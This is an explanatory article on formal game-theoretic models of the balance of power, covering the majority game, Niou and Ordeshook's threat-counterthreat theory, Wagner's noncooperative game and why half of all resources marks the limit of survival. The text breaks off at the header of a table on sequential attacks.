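# Formal models of the balance of power and the half-of-resources limit

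## What the models ask and the terms they use

The balance of power is an old explanation of how states survive with no government above them. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the rest combine against it. Since the 1980s, game theorists have turned this explanation into mathematical models. The models assume self-interested actors under anarchy, which here means only that no outside authority enforces agreements. Theorists use them to study whether all the actors can survive and how large one can grow before the others cannot stop it. In the best-known models, the others can together check an actor that holds less than half of all resources, but not one that holds more. This claim is called the majority limit. The actors are usually states, but the same mathematics applies to the members of a junta or to AI agents.

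### Why the verbal theory needed models

People argued about the balance of power for centuries without settling what the phrase meant. Haas (1953), in *The Balance of Power: Prescription, Concept, or Propaganda?*, complained that writers defined it in different ways or not at all, and that several separate theories used it as their central concept. Haas cites Raymond Garthoff's count of 250 uses in Soviet writing. The phrase meant the general relation of forces in 136 of them, the distribution of power in 87, an equilibrium in 17, and a preponderance, nearly the opposite of an equilibrium, in 10. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), whose book contains much of the formal theory, were still making the same complaint. In a passage that Van Belle (1998) quotes in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, they list four things scholars might mean: a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description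 of international systems, the goals of decision makers, or advice on how to achieve peace.

Scholars also disagreed about whether equal or unequal power keeps the peace. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, identifies two schools. Hans Morgenthau, Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer, among others, thought an even distribution more stable. A. F. K. Organski and Geoffrey Blainey thought a preponderance more stable. Organski argued that a much stronger side gets what it wants without a fight, and that the weaker side would be foolish to start one. Powell points out that each school focuses on one of two opposing effects of a shift in power. As a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival knows this and demands more. The first effect makes war less likely and the second makes it more likely, and it is hard to tell by intuition which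 is bigger.

Statistical studies also disagreed about whether an even distribution of power is more stable than an uneven one. In Powell's survey, Siverson and Tennefoss find that it is, Kim and Moul find that it is less stable, and Singer, Bremer and Stuckey find that it was more stable in the nineteenth century and less stable in the twentieth. Other researchers found no significant relation. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, argued that each of these contradictory claims can be derived from some plausible set of premises. If he is right, the disagreement is about premises, which anyone building a formal model must at least write down.

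Most of this argument concerns the likelihood of war, whereas the majority limit is a claim about survival. The two are separate because states can fight often and all survive, or one can absorb another without fighting. The limit is of little interest with fewer than three actors, since the larger of two simply beats the smaller if there is no uncertainty about who would win. The models of the majority limit are about coalitions that can block a bid for hegemony. Powell leaves that argument aside because Powell's own model has only two states.

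### Resources, coalitions and the half mark

Resources are both what actors want and the measure of their strength, and R stands for the total. Combining territory, money and arms into one number is crude, but the double role matters because an actor that takes ten units from a neighbour becomes both richer and stronger by ten units. *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, a chapter of the 1989 book, gives the game only one explicit rule, that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. In the basic version, luck plays no part, fighting uses up no resources, and a coalition is exactly as strong as the sum of its members.

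A winning coalition is a set of actors that together hold more than R/2. It is a minimal winning coalition if it stops winning when any one member leaves. An actor that belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition is essential, and every other actor is inessential. An actor with more than R/2 is predominant, and an actor with exactly R/2 is near-predominant.

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have 100 units between them, and a coalition needs more than 50 to win. Here are three ways to divide the units.

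| Holdings of A, B, C, D | Minimal winning coalitions | Essential actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 35, 20, 5 | A with B; A with C; B with C | A, B and C |
| 50, 25, 20, 5 | A with B; A with C; A with D | all four |
| 51, 24, 20, 5 | A alone | A |

In the first row C holds half as much as A but is just as useful as a partner, because any two of the three larger states can win. Every winning coalition that includes D would also win without it. A, B and D together have 80 units, for example, but A and B would win on their own. In the second row A is near-predominant, and D has become essential even though it still has only five units, because A now needs so little help that five units are enough. In the third row A has one more unit and can win alone.

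How much an actor matters to the others depends on whether it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and its holdings alone do not show this. This is why the word "essential" is so central to the later theory.

If an actor holds r of the total resources R, all the others together hold R − r. The actor outweighs them when r > R − r, or r > R/2. An actor with 51 percent therefore outweighs all the others combined, however many there are. In a sentence from 1942 that opens the book's chapter *System stability and the balance of power*, Wright described the balance of power as a system in which every would-be aggressor expects to meet "an invincible combination of the others". Under the simple rule of conflict, such a combination exists exactly when the aggressor holds less than half of the resources.

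The arithmetic assumes that strengths add up and that the stronger side always wins. Relaxing either assumption can change the limit. A larger gap is that the arithmetic leaves out incentives. When an actor holds less than R/2, the others are strong enough together to stop it, but they may prefer to stand aside or to join the aggressor for a share of the spoils. Game theory is needed to determine whether they have reason to combine.

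### The majority game and its empty core

Game theorists treat promises in one of two ways. In a cooperative model, agreements are binding, so once a coalition has agreed on a plan and a division of the gains, its members carry them out. The analyst needs to know only what each coalition can obtain. In a noncooperative model, agreements are not binding. The analyst has to specify who moves when and what each actor knows, and a promise counts only if keeping it will be in its maker's interest when the time comes. Noncooperative models seem better suited to anarchy, where no authority enforces agreements, but cooperative models are easier to work with and produced the result that later modelers had to answer.

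That result comes from the simplest majority game. Three actors start with 30 units each, so R is 90. Any two can defeat the third, take everything and divide it as they like. Suppose A and B combine and take 45 each, leaving C with nothing. C can then offer B 60 and keep 30. Both gain, so B deserts A. A, now with nothing, can offer C 45, which beats C's 30, and keep 45. This leaves B with nothing, and the bargaining can continue in the same way.

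Every division has this problem. In any division, at least one actor gets a positive amount, x, and the other two together get 90 − x. Those two are a winning coalition, so they can take all 90 and each gain x/2 at the third actor's expense. Algebra gives the same result. For a division to be safe, each pair must already be getting at least 90. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts each actor twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 270, but it is only 180.

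The core of a game is the set of outcomes that no coalition is both able and willing to overturn. In the three-actor majority game, the core is empty. The proof holds whenever each actor has less than half of the total, even if their shares are unequal, because the others can then always outvote or outfight any one of them. The core is also empty for the case in the first row of the table.

Majority games have a nonempty core when a player has a veto. *The Core*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which political parties divide $100 million and a proposal needs 80 percent of the votes. Every winning coalition must include both party A and party B, so any division of the whole sum between those two is in the core. In the second row of the table, A holds exactly half, so no coalition can win without A, while A can win with any one of the others.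 If a division gave B anything, A could combine with C and take it, so the only division in the core gives A all 100 units. In the third row, A can win alone. An actor worried about survival in the winner-take-all game therefore faces either a rival large enough to take everything or, if no actor is that large, a division that some coalition can always overturn.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed a less demanding idea, the stable set. No outcome in the set overturns another, and every outcome outside the set is overturned by one inside. In the 90-unit game, the three divisions that give 45 to each of two actors and nothing to the third form such a set. Moving from one of them to another never makes two actors strictly better off. In any other division, at least two actors have less than 45 and would both gain by splitting the 90 units evenly between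 themselves. The stable set therefore narrows the possible outcomes, but each one that remains eliminates an actor.

The majority game fits states badly in one respect. A voter who gets nothing from one bargain still has a vote in the next, which is how C came back from zero in the example, but a state that loses all its resources is eliminated. Its conquerors then face each other, and unless they divided the spoils exactly evenly, the larger can overcome the smaller. A state with any foresight might therefore refuse to join a winning coalition, a calculation the simple game does not model.

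### Two kinds of stability, and a short chronology

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose separate two conditions that verbal theory tended to run together. A system has system stability if every actor can guarantee its own survival, even though its resources may change. It has resource stability if no actor or coalition can upset the current distribution of resources; in their theory, only differences in economic growth can then alter it. Van Belle describes a resource-stable system as frozen. Resource stability guarantees system stability, because actors that cannot lose resources to the others cannot be eliminated by them. The reverse does not hold, since provinces might change hands in every generation while all the states survive. The majority game's empty core means that coalitions can overturn every division of resources, but it does not by itself show that they can destroy an actor.

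The modern search for that way out began with Morton Kaplan's *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). The first of its six models of international systems was a balance-of-power system of perhaps six or seven states of roughly equal strength. These states followed "essential rules", one of which was to stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor. Kaplan's "essential" is not the later technical term. In a 1958 review, *Theoretical systems and political realities*, the economist Kenneth Boulding admired the attempt but objected that Kaplan did not explain how states come to accept such rules or how a state becomes essential, as eighteenth-century Poland clearly had not. The objection is serious because a model whose states follow a rule against eliminating each other assumes their survival instead of explaining it.

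William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) applied cooperative game theory to politics and gave the actors no rule of restraint. Economic models tend to reach equilibrium on their own, but Riker concluded that in politics "fundamental instability seems inherent and ineradicable". The 1989 book quotes this passage at the head of its chapter *Resource stability and the balance of power*.

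The first full formal reply to Riker came more than twenty years later, in Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986). The paper attributes Riker's mistake to the assumption that actors can enforce coalition agreements, rather than to the zero-sum contest or the lack of repeated play. In Wagner's noncooperative game, which has no such enforcement, systems of two to five actors can be stable. Wagner concluded that states might be less secure if they were better able to make binding agreements.

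Niou and Ordeshook were developing their own theory at the same time, and their 1989 book with Rose extended it. Wagner gave up cooperative theory, but Niou and Ordeshook say in their *Summary and conclusions* that they borrowed from it. They still found that both system stability and resource stability are possible among states that pursue only their own interests. Enforceable agreements were therefore probably not the only problem with Riker's argument. It also matters what a threatened actor can do before the threat is carried out. In the majority game the victim simply loses, but in Niou and Ordeshook's model it can respond to a threat with an offer of its own. The essential actors are those that can always save themselves this way.

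## Threats and counterthreats: why half of all resources is the limit

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published their cooperative model in 1986, restated it in the first section of a 1987 article on preventive war, and expanded it with Gregory Rose in chapters 2 to 4 of the 1989 book. Conflict in the model works much as it does in the majority game, except that states put survival ahead of gain, and a threatened state can make an offer before the attackers move. These two changes save many, but not all, of the states that would be eliminated in the majority game.

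### What the model assumes

The book's single rule of conflict is not enough to produce results on its own, so the theory adds several assumptions:

- The total, R, is fixed. Growth enters the theory only later.
- One state can hand any amount of its resources to another, and nothing is lost on the way.
- Every state knows what all the others hold and want.
- A state cares first about surviving. Among the outcomes in which it survives, it prefers the one that leaves it with the most.
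- The side with more resources wins for certain, at no cost, and absorbs what the losers had. If the two sides are exactly equal, neither can defeat the other.
- Every state is on one side or the other.

The last assumption is the reason a coalition needs more than half of all resources instead of just more than its victim has. A state with 50 units could beat a state with 10 in a straight fight, but in this model it also faces everyone who has not joined the attack. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, a model of struggles inside juntas, point out that a later version of the theory makes the same assumption. Their own model lets actors stay out of fights. One of their examples is the Second Roman Triumvirate, in which Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC and Mark Antony did not intervene. If enough actors stay out as Antony did, an attacker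 can win with much less than half of all resources.

A state that puts survival first cannot safely let another hold more than half of all resources, or R/2. In the game with three states of 30 units each, A and B plan to split C's holdings and finish with 45 apiece. In the majority game, C could win B back by offering it 60 and keeping 30, and bidding of this kind made the core empty. When survival comes first, C would never make that offer, because B would then hold two-thirds of the total and could take the other 30 as well. The most that C can safely let B have is 45. The same limit applies to A, so neither A nor C can bid above R/2 for B's support.

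C can reach that ceiling by giving B 15 units before any attack begins. B gets the 45 it would have gained by fighting, and C survives with 15.

Agreements in this model are only partly binding. Coalition members carry out their agreed plan, but each expects any partner who ends up with more than half of all resources to turn on the rest. This awkwardly mixes the cooperative and noncooperative approaches, and it raises the question of what would happen if states could not rely on agreements at all.

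### Threats, counterthreats and the theorem

A threat consists of a winning coalition and a new distribution of resources that all coalition members prefer to the present one, at the expense of at least one state outside the coalition. A threatened state can reply with a counterthreat, which proposes a different distribution and a different winning coalition to support it. The new coalition must include at least one of the original attackers, since two separate groups cannot both hold more than half of all resources. The counterthreat can be an attack on another state or a gift to one of the attackers.

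In outline, a counterthreat is viable if two conditions hold: the attackers who change sides do at least as well as they would have under the threat, and the new partners cannot win without the state that made the proposal.

The central theorem is that a system has system stability if and only if every state in it is essential.

Suppose first that state j is inessential. Every minimal winning coalition leaves j out, so some group can always attack it. Any winning coalition that j proposes in reply would also win without j, so its other members would all prefer to drop j and divide its share among themselves. State j therefore has no viable counterthreat, and the others can eliminate it.

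Suppose that j is essential and that a coalition C threatens it. By definition, j belongs to some minimal winning coalition D. D cannot contain all of C, because C wins on its own and D would then win without j. So at least one member k of C is outside D. j can respond to the threat by proposing that D form instead and that its members divide the resources k would have received. The members of C who are also in D do at least as well as before, and j keeps something. They cannot drop j, because D does not win without it.

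The majority limit follows because a predominant state is a winning coalition by itself, which makes every other state inessential. With exactly three states, the limit is both necessary and sufficient for survival, because if each holds less than half, any two of them hold more than half and all three are essential. With four or more states, some can be inessential even if each holds less than half.

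The proof covers only one exchange of offers, which matters when there are many states of similar size. Suppose there are five states with 20 units each. Any three of them can win, so all five are essential. If four of them plan to split the fifth's 20 units, the fifth cannot save itself by giving resources to a neighbour, because even all 20 units would bring the neighbour to only 40, short of 50. It has to propose a new attack, for example with the first and second states against the third and fourth. But the third and fourth can then make an offer that brings the first state up to 50, partly out of the fifth's holdings. The first state can get 50 from either side, and a cooperative model does not specify an order of moves, so it cannot determine which side makes the final offer. The theorem is more convincing when one state is already large enough for a single gift to end the bargaining.

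### How a small state buys its survival

In a system of five states, A to E have 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units respectively. R is 300, so half is 150. A and any one of the others together hold at least 160. The four smaller states together hold 180, but would drop to 140 or less if any one of them left. Every state is therefore essential.

Suppose A and B threaten to attack E and share its 40 units equally. E can reply by giving A 30 units.

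| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 120 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| If A and B attack E | 140 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| If E gives A 30 units | 150 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

A prefers 150 to 140. B can raise its bid by letting A have 30 of E's units and taking only 10 for itself, but this only matches E's offer. Since fighting uses up no resources in the basic model, A will choose E's gift only if it has at least a slight preference for gaining resources peacefully. B cannot offer more, because with 31 of E's units A would hold 151 and could eliminate B next. The other states cannot prevent the transfer by force, because A and E together hold 160 units to their 140.

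E has to give A exactly 30 units. If it gave 29, A would hold 149 and someone could still tempt it with one more unit. If it gave 31, A would be predominant and could take everything, including the nine units E had kept.

E can always make this offer to one of its attackers, because the other three states hold only 140 between them and cannot threaten E without A.

After the gift, resources stop changing hands. B, C, D and E together hold the other 150 units, so they cannot defeat A and A cannot defeat them. Every winning coalition must now include A, which will join only if it gains something. Any gain would take A above half and allow it to eliminate its partners. The others stop because they fear A, and this protects even E, which has only ten units left.

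In the winner-take-all game, the only division in the core gave everything to a state with exactly half of all resources. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, no one will help the largest state gain more than half. A state with exactly half can still veto every winning coalition, but the veto now protects the existing distribution.

E survives by giving three-quarters of its resources to A, the most powerful state in the system. Under traditional theory, E would join other states against A, so this looks more like appeasement. The appeasement is safe because the other states can hold A at 150.

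The timing of the gift also matters. In a footnote to the 1986 article, Wagner credits Powell and Niou with independently suggesting that a victim could bring one attacker up to R/2, but he adds that this works only if the other attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If the other attacker can make a counteroffer first, Wagner argues, it and the victim would rather join forces against the intended recipient than let the recipient exploit the offer. How much a state must give up to survive therefore depends on who can act first, which a cooperative model does not specify.

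The four smaller states can also threaten A, since together they have 180 units against its 120. But all four have to join, while A has to win over only one of them. It can offer that state a larger share of what the two could take from the other three. A's size therefore gives it a bargaining advantage here well below half of all resources, even though A cannot eliminate anyone on its own.

### Nobody near half, and one state still lost

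In a system of four states with 80, 80, 60 and 40 units, R is 260 and half is 130. D, the state with 40 units, can be eliminated even though the largest states have only about 31 percent each, well below the majority limit.

A and B hold 160 together, and either of them holds 140 with C. D brings either A or B up to only 120. Any group of three that includes D contains two states that could win without it, so D is inessential. D also cannot save itself by transferring resources, because raising A or B to 130, half the total, would take 50 units and D has only 40.

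The three larger states have no reason to fear eliminating D, although foresight can make states reluctant to join a winning coalition in other cases. They might divide D's units so that they finish with 95, 95 and 70. Each would still hold less than half of all resources, which in a three-state system makes all of them essential.

D's danger depends on how close the largest state is to holding half of all resources, not just on D's own size. D is in danger with 15 percent of all resources, while a state with only 5 percent is safe if some other state holds exactly half. If A holds r₁ and D holds r₄, D must transfer R/2 − r₁ to A to raise it to half, which leaves D with r₁ + r₄ − R/2. The next table keeps D at 40 units and moves resources from B and C to A.

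| Holdings of A, B, C, D | Gift needed to bring A to 130 | What D can keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80, 80, 60, 40 | 50 | nothing: D cannot pay |
| 95, 65, 60, 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 110, 55, 55, 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 130, 45, 45, 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 131, 45, 44, 40 | no gift helps | nothing: A can take everything |

D becomes safer as A grows, until A holds half of all resources. If A gains one more unit, D has no defence. A more equal distribution among the leading states is worse for D, because any two of them can then form a majority without it.

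This differs from the older idea that the balance of power protects weak states. *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* opens with quotations that include one from George Quester, who wrote in 1977 that uninvolved powers would tend to help whichever side was losing a war, to stop it from disappearing into "an emerging colossus". In the four-state example, three states divide the spoils and none comes near half of all resources, so no state has a reason to intervene. D would be safe if some coalition always stood ready to oppose any attack, whether or not it needed D's help, but a theory that assumed this would still have to explain what the defenders gained.

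The majority limit is therefore a condition for protecting the group from a single dominant actor. It does not guarantee that each weak actor survives, because several mid-sized actors can together eliminate a weak one, even if none of them could overpower the whole group alone.

### Why resources settle only at exactly half

Chapter 3 of the 1989 book deals with survival, and chapter 4 with whether surviving states can also keep their resources. A government that is certain to survive may still fight over a province, and Niou and colleagues treat resources as a separate problem because they think resource instability can also upset a system and lead to conflict.

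Their answer is that resource stability requires one state to hold exactly half. It is easiest to see why by ruling out the alternatives.

If one state holds more than half of all resources, it can take everything, so the distribution is not stable. If there are at least three states and each holds less than half, a winning coalition can threaten an outsider and divide the gains so that no member ends up with more than half. The outsider may have a viable counterthreat, but it must then win over at least one attacker by offering at least as much as the threat promised, which is more than that attacker has now. If the outsider has no viable counterthreat, it loses all its resources. In either case, the distribution changes.

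The remaining case is a near-predominant state, which holds exactly half of all resources. Every winning coalition needs this state, and no partner can safely give it more, as in the five-state example after E's gift. Every other state, however small, is also essential and therefore survives too. With only two states, the same condition means an even split.

The condition is useful even though it holds only at exactly half of all resources, because states can reach that point through bargaining. Threatened states have a reason to bring one state to half, and with full information they can calculate the exact amount required. In the model, bargaining stops once a state holds exactly half. A related game in which wealth is voting strength also has stable outcomes with one actor at half, although the reasoning is different.

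Growth can disturb the arrangement, since a state with exactly half of all resources becomes predominant as soon as it outgrows the rest. This fits Arthur Lee Burns's 1968 hypothesis, which Niou and colleagues also quote, that power politics among more than two states tends towards an equilibrium that only outside changes can upset. The model gives this hypothesis a precise meaning when one state holds exactly half, but does not support it for other distributions, in which the bargaining itself moves resources between states.

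The book's conclusion similarly differs from Hans Morgenthau's well-known claim that the balance of power is "inevitable". Niou and colleagues conclude that both sorts of stability are possible. They present this as agreeing with the intuition behind the traditional theory, and in one sense it does, since Riker had thought instability inherent in politics. But the theorem also allows many systems like the one with 80, 80, 60 and 40 units, in which self-interested states eliminate one of their number. Competition for power does not guarantee that the starting distribution will be a safe one.

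### Where the number half comes from

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose built the limit of one half into their rule for winning, so it is not a discovery that could be checked against history. The limit follows from assuming that strengths add up, that the larger side always wins and that every state takes a side. It also depends on the rule for ties, under which equal sides cannot defeat each other, so a state with exactly half of all resources can neither conquer the rest nor fall to them. If attackers won ties, a state with exactly half could take everything, and the system would not come to rest there.

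Given the rule, they proved that a state can save itself if it is essential but not if it is inessential, and that resources stop moving only when one state holds exactly half. The first result shows that threatened states can have a way out even though the majority game's core is empty. The second shows that resources settle only in a very unequal distribution, although the word "balance" might suggest rough equality.

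The half mark can appear in a model without a guarantee of survival. In *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025), countries divide their power among their relations with others instead of bargaining over coalitions and spoils. When all the countries are hostile to each other, the dividing line is still half of all power, because the comparison is again between one country and the sum of the rest. A country with more power than all the others combined is safe, and it is the only one that is. If no country is dominant, however, there can be an equilibrium in which every country is precarious, meaning that none dominates but all are vulnerable. Under mutual hostility, no distribution of power makes all the countries safe at once. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the guarantee of survival comes from the victim's ability to make an offer that an attacker will accept.

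Some later papers do not distinguish the condition for resource stability from the condition for survival. Polborn and Polborn, in their survey of related work, write that in Niou and Ordeshook's 1990 model "stability requires that one agent controls exactly half of the resources". In the cooperative theory, this is the condition for resource stability. Their choice is understandable because stability in their own model means that nobody starts a fight. But a reader could easily mistake this for the condition for survival, since Niou and Ordeshook ask in the abstract of *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) when the balance of power and collective security ensure the sovereignty of all states. Van Belle distinguishes the two conditions.

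Anyone who wrongly treats exactly half as the condition for survival would conclude that some state is doomed in the distribution 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, although every state in it is essential and E can save itself with 30 units. They would also conclude that almost no real system could preserve all its members, since no country is likely to hold exactly half of all resources.

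## Stability when no agreement can be enforced

The cooperative theory assumes that states in a coalition carry out the plan they agreed on, but under anarchy nobody can make them do so. Niou and Ordeshook came to see this as a serious gap. In *Alliances in Anarchic International Systems* (1994), they criticize applications of traditional cooperative game theory for ignoring enforcement, a criticism that also applies to much of their own earlier work.

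Enforcement matters most when two states want to destroy a third. Suppose A, B and C hold 120, 100 and 80 units. R is 300, so half is 150. A and B could agree to destroy C and divide its holdings, with A taking 30 and B taking 50. Each would then hold 150, and neither could defeat the other. If a court could enforce this contract, and A and B signed it before C had time to make an offer, C could not save itself.

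Without the court, B has to consider what could happen before the division is complete. Suppose A has collected its 30 units while B has collected only 20 of its 50. A now has 150, B has 120 and C has 30. One more unit from C would make A predominant, and only A's promise keeps it from taking that unit. B and C can still hold A at 150 if B switches sides now, but if B waits, it may lose everything. B therefore has good reason to stop early or never to start, and C survives because its enemies cannot rely on each other. Cases like this help explain Wagner's counterintuitive conclusion that states might be less secure if they could make binding agreements.

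To study the problem properly, a model has to specify who can do what, and when. Wagner (1986) and Niou and Ordeshook (1990) did this with games in extensive form, which set out every possible sequence of moves, what each player knows at each point, and what everyone gets at the end. The two games are otherwise quite different, since Wagner's states fight and redeploy while Niou and Ordeshook's mostly bargain.

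### Wagner's game of attack and redeployment

In Wagner's game, states take turns directing their resources at another state, and each knows what the others have already chosen. An attacker that nobody opposes absorbs its victim's resources at a limited rate, so conquest is gradual, whereas a winning coalition in the majority game takes everything at once. A state can also redirect its resources to a new target, but this takes time.

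Suppose A and B attack C. If C directs its forces at B, A meets no resistance and begins to absorb C's resources. B can see A approaching half of the total. Once A holds more than half, B and C together can no longer stop it, so B has to turn on A before then, and C has good reason to help. The attack on C breaks up, and C survives with fewer resources.

How much C keeps depends on how quickly A can absorb resources compared with how quickly the others can redeploy. Wagner calls this formula "somewhat artificial" and puts more weight on the general point that a victim benefits when its attackers cannot stop each other from exploiting its division. He suggests the American and Soviet quarrel over Germany as a possible example. The fit is loose, because Germany had already lost the war and stayed divided for four decades.

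Wagner compares constant-sum systems, in which one state's gain is always another's loss, with systems in which interests are less opposed, and finds that conflict of interest promotes stability. The attackers' rivalry also explains this result, because if A and B had no quarrel, B would not mind A growing, and C would have nobody to turn to.

B turns on A to save itself, and its decision does not depend on repeated cooperation, a promise or a reputation. Many theories of cooperation under anarchy start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by cheating. If they play repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. Wagner points out that the balance-of-power game has a different structure and that results about the Prisoner's Dilemma do not apply to it.

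### Why three is the most stable number

A game can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy alone. Wagner applies a demanding test of stability, in which even one equilibrium where a state disappears counts against the system.

Wagner shows that for any number of states from two to five, some distributions of resources in a constant-sum system are stable, though not necessarily all.

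Two states are safe only if they are exactly equal, so any change in their relative holdings leaves one of them unsafe. Three states are safe if none holds more than half of all resources, as in the cooperative theory. This condition is not enough for four or five states, because three large states can absorb a small one without any of them approaching half, and none of the attackers then has a reason to switch sides and defend it.

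Three is therefore the largest number of states for which every state is safe whenever none is predominant, and a three-state system, unlike a two-state one, can meet that condition without an exact tie. This is the most useful way to understand Wagner's claim that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. The claim does not mean that a system of six must lose a member. Niou and Ordeshook's later model has no upper limit on the number of states.

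Wagner's result also does not mean that three states will live in peace. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) studies three historical systems with three great powers: the successors of Alexander in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and the late Northern and Southern Dynasties in the sixth. It concludes that such systems are more warlike than those with two powers or with many. This is compatible with Wagner's result, because states can fight constantly and all survive. Motin also finds that when one of the three powers suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race to prey on it. This is harder to reconcile with Wagner's game, where that race is supposed to save the victim. The race may fail to save it if one of the racers passes half of the total resources before the other can react, or already had more than half at the start.

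Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, reaches a similar conclusion about war by a different route. In the standard two-state bargaining model, there is always some agreement that both states prefer to war if they have full information and can commit to the terms. Gallop finds that war can be an equilibrium even under these conditions once a third state joins the bargaining. A third state can therefore help the others survive while making it harder for all of them to agree.

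Wagner finds at least one distribution in each type of system that leads to peace as well as survival. The more stable of these distributions are unequal. This agrees with the cooperative theory, in which resources stop changing hands only when one state has exactly half.

### The threat game, move by move

Wagner's rules do not let a victim buy off an attacker with a gift of resources. Niou and Ordeshook built such gifts into their 1990 model. In their working paper *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), they say they developed the model in "a continuing dialogue" with Wagner.

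The threat game goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a state. That state can leave things as they are or propose a threat, which names a winning coalition and a new distribution of resources.
2. The proposed partners accept or refuse. The threat goes ahead only if all of them accept.
3. A threatened state can respond with a counterthreat or offer to transfer resources to another state.
4. If neither response succeeds, the coalition carries out its threat.

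If a counterthreat is accepted, it replaces the original threat, and its targets can make counterthreats of their own. After resources change hands, by force or by transfer, bargaining resumes from the new distribution.

Most parts of this model come from the cooperative theory, but a state can no longer count on a partner that has a better offer. A state that agrees to an attack at the second step may desert at the third, and any state inviting it to join has to allow for this. Because the proposer is chosen at random, no state has the advantage of always going first.

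The rules also set the order of offers, which the cooperative theory did not specify, so each state can work out where a chain of threats and responses will lead before starting one.

### Which coalitions can make a threat pay

Most threats are unprofitable. A coalition strong enough to defeat its victim may still have no reason to try, because the victim can buy off one attacker or persuade it to change sides. Niou and Ordeshook call a coalition *advantaged* if it can make a profitable threat. In the three-state case, a coalition is advantaged if at least one member gains and none loses after the victim's best response, and the victim cannot break up the coalition by offering a member something better.

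When a victim has to give up resources, it transfers just enough to one attacker to raise that attacker to exactly half of all resources, as in the cooperative theory. It will choose the largest attacker, which needs the smallest transfer. Profitable threats therefore end with one state at half, even if the attackers proposed a very different division, because the victim's response determines where the resources go.

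The next table applies this to the distribution of 120, 100 and 80.

| Coalition | Victim | Cheapest gift | A, B, C after the gift | Can the victim split the coalition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with C | B | 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 | No |
| B with C | A | 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 | No |
| A with B | C | 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 | Yes, by inviting B to attack A |

If A and B threaten C, C can propose to B that they attack A instead. B would gain nothing from C's more obvious response, which is to give A 30 units, so this proposal is a better offer to B. A would then lose least by giving B 50 units, which would bring B to 150. B prefers this to staying at 100, so it deserts A. C keeps all 80 of its units, and A falls from 120 to 70. A can foresee this, so it will neither propose nor accept a joint attack with B on C.

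The two largest states therefore cannot profit by combining against the smallest, although under a binding contract they could have finished with 150 each.

B cannot use C's tactic when A and C threaten it. It could invite C to join an attack on A, but A would respond by giving units to B, because B needs 50 to reach half and C needs 70. C would have 80 units whether or not it changed sides, so B cannot offer it any gain. B's best response is to give A 30 units and keep 70. The same reasoning applies when B and C threaten A, which has to give B 50 units and is also left with 70.

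The victim ends up with the same amount whether it is A or B. One state finishes with R/2 and C keeps its 80 units, so the loser has R/2 minus C's holdings, or 150 − 80 = 70. Either A or B may therefore become the smallest state in the system.

C does well because both of the other states need it as a partner, and because it is too far from half for either to find it worth giving resources to. In the cooperative theory, A and B could threaten C, which might then have to give up 30 units to survive. In the noncooperative model, C loses nothing, because A knows that making the threat would be a mistake. The smallest of these three states is therefore better protected in the noncooperative model, even though no state can rely on agreements.

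A weakness of the example is that C never gains from the threats it joins, so it has no strong reason to help A, help B or do anything at all. It loses nothing by joining, and it would profit if the victim somehow failed to respond, but this is a weak motive. The model therefore does not predict which of the two larger states will lose. Motin finds that the two weaker powers in a three-power system usually ally against the strongest, which corresponds to B with C. In the model, only that pair and A with C can make a profitable threat, and nothing in the arithmetic makes B with C more likely.

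### What keeps essential states alive

Niou and Ordeshook's main result is that no state is eliminated when all states are essential, so the survival half of the cooperative theorem holds without binding agreements. They claim only to have shown that there is "at least one world" in which anarchy yields stability, and the working paper compares this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

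States in the model base their decisions only on the current distribution of resources and the current threat, and ignore past events. This makes the result more impressive in one respect, because survival does not depend on fear of later punishment. But real states do remember, which could allow them to punish aggressors together. Niou and Ordeshook (1991), in *Realism Versus Neoliberalism*, treat this arrangement as a separate equilibrium called collective security. Memory could also allow aggressors to follow a plan with several stages.

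The states are also cautious, in that they do not join a threat that might leave them worse off, even if it might also leave them better off. In the three-state example, if A and B were equally likely to be the one that reaches 150, each could expect an average of 110 units, which is ten less than A has now and ten more than B has. A would prefer to avoid a contest, but B would welcome one if it cared only about averages, even though it might fall to 70. The guarantee of survival would be harder to prove for states willing to gamble like this, especially if they could be eliminated.

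The game also freezes once a state has half of all resources. Suppose B has given resources to A, so that A, B and C hold 150, 70 and 80 units. C would like to conquer B, which would bring C to 150 units and leave A's holdings unchanged. But C needs A's help, and A has nothing to gain. A might agree to help if C could offer something the model leaves out, such as a trade concession. And if A could stand aside, C's 80 units would beat B's 70. The freeze therefore depends on states valuing only one resource and on every state taking a side.

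### Attacking victims one after another

Niou and Ordeshook themselves identify another way the guarantee might fail. Several states could agree to attack victims in turn, which can eliminate inessential states and perhaps small essential ones too.

A system in which states A, B, C and D have 80, 80, 60 and 40 units, and half the total is 130, shows why such a plan is tempting. If A and C threaten B first, B can give A 50 units, and the game freezes at 130, 30, 60 and 40. D survives, although it is inessential, because A and C threatened B instead. If A and C first take 20 units each from D, then A, B and C have 100, 80 and 80. When A and C then threaten B, B needs to give A only 30 units, and the game freezes at 130, 50 and 80.

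| Plan | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
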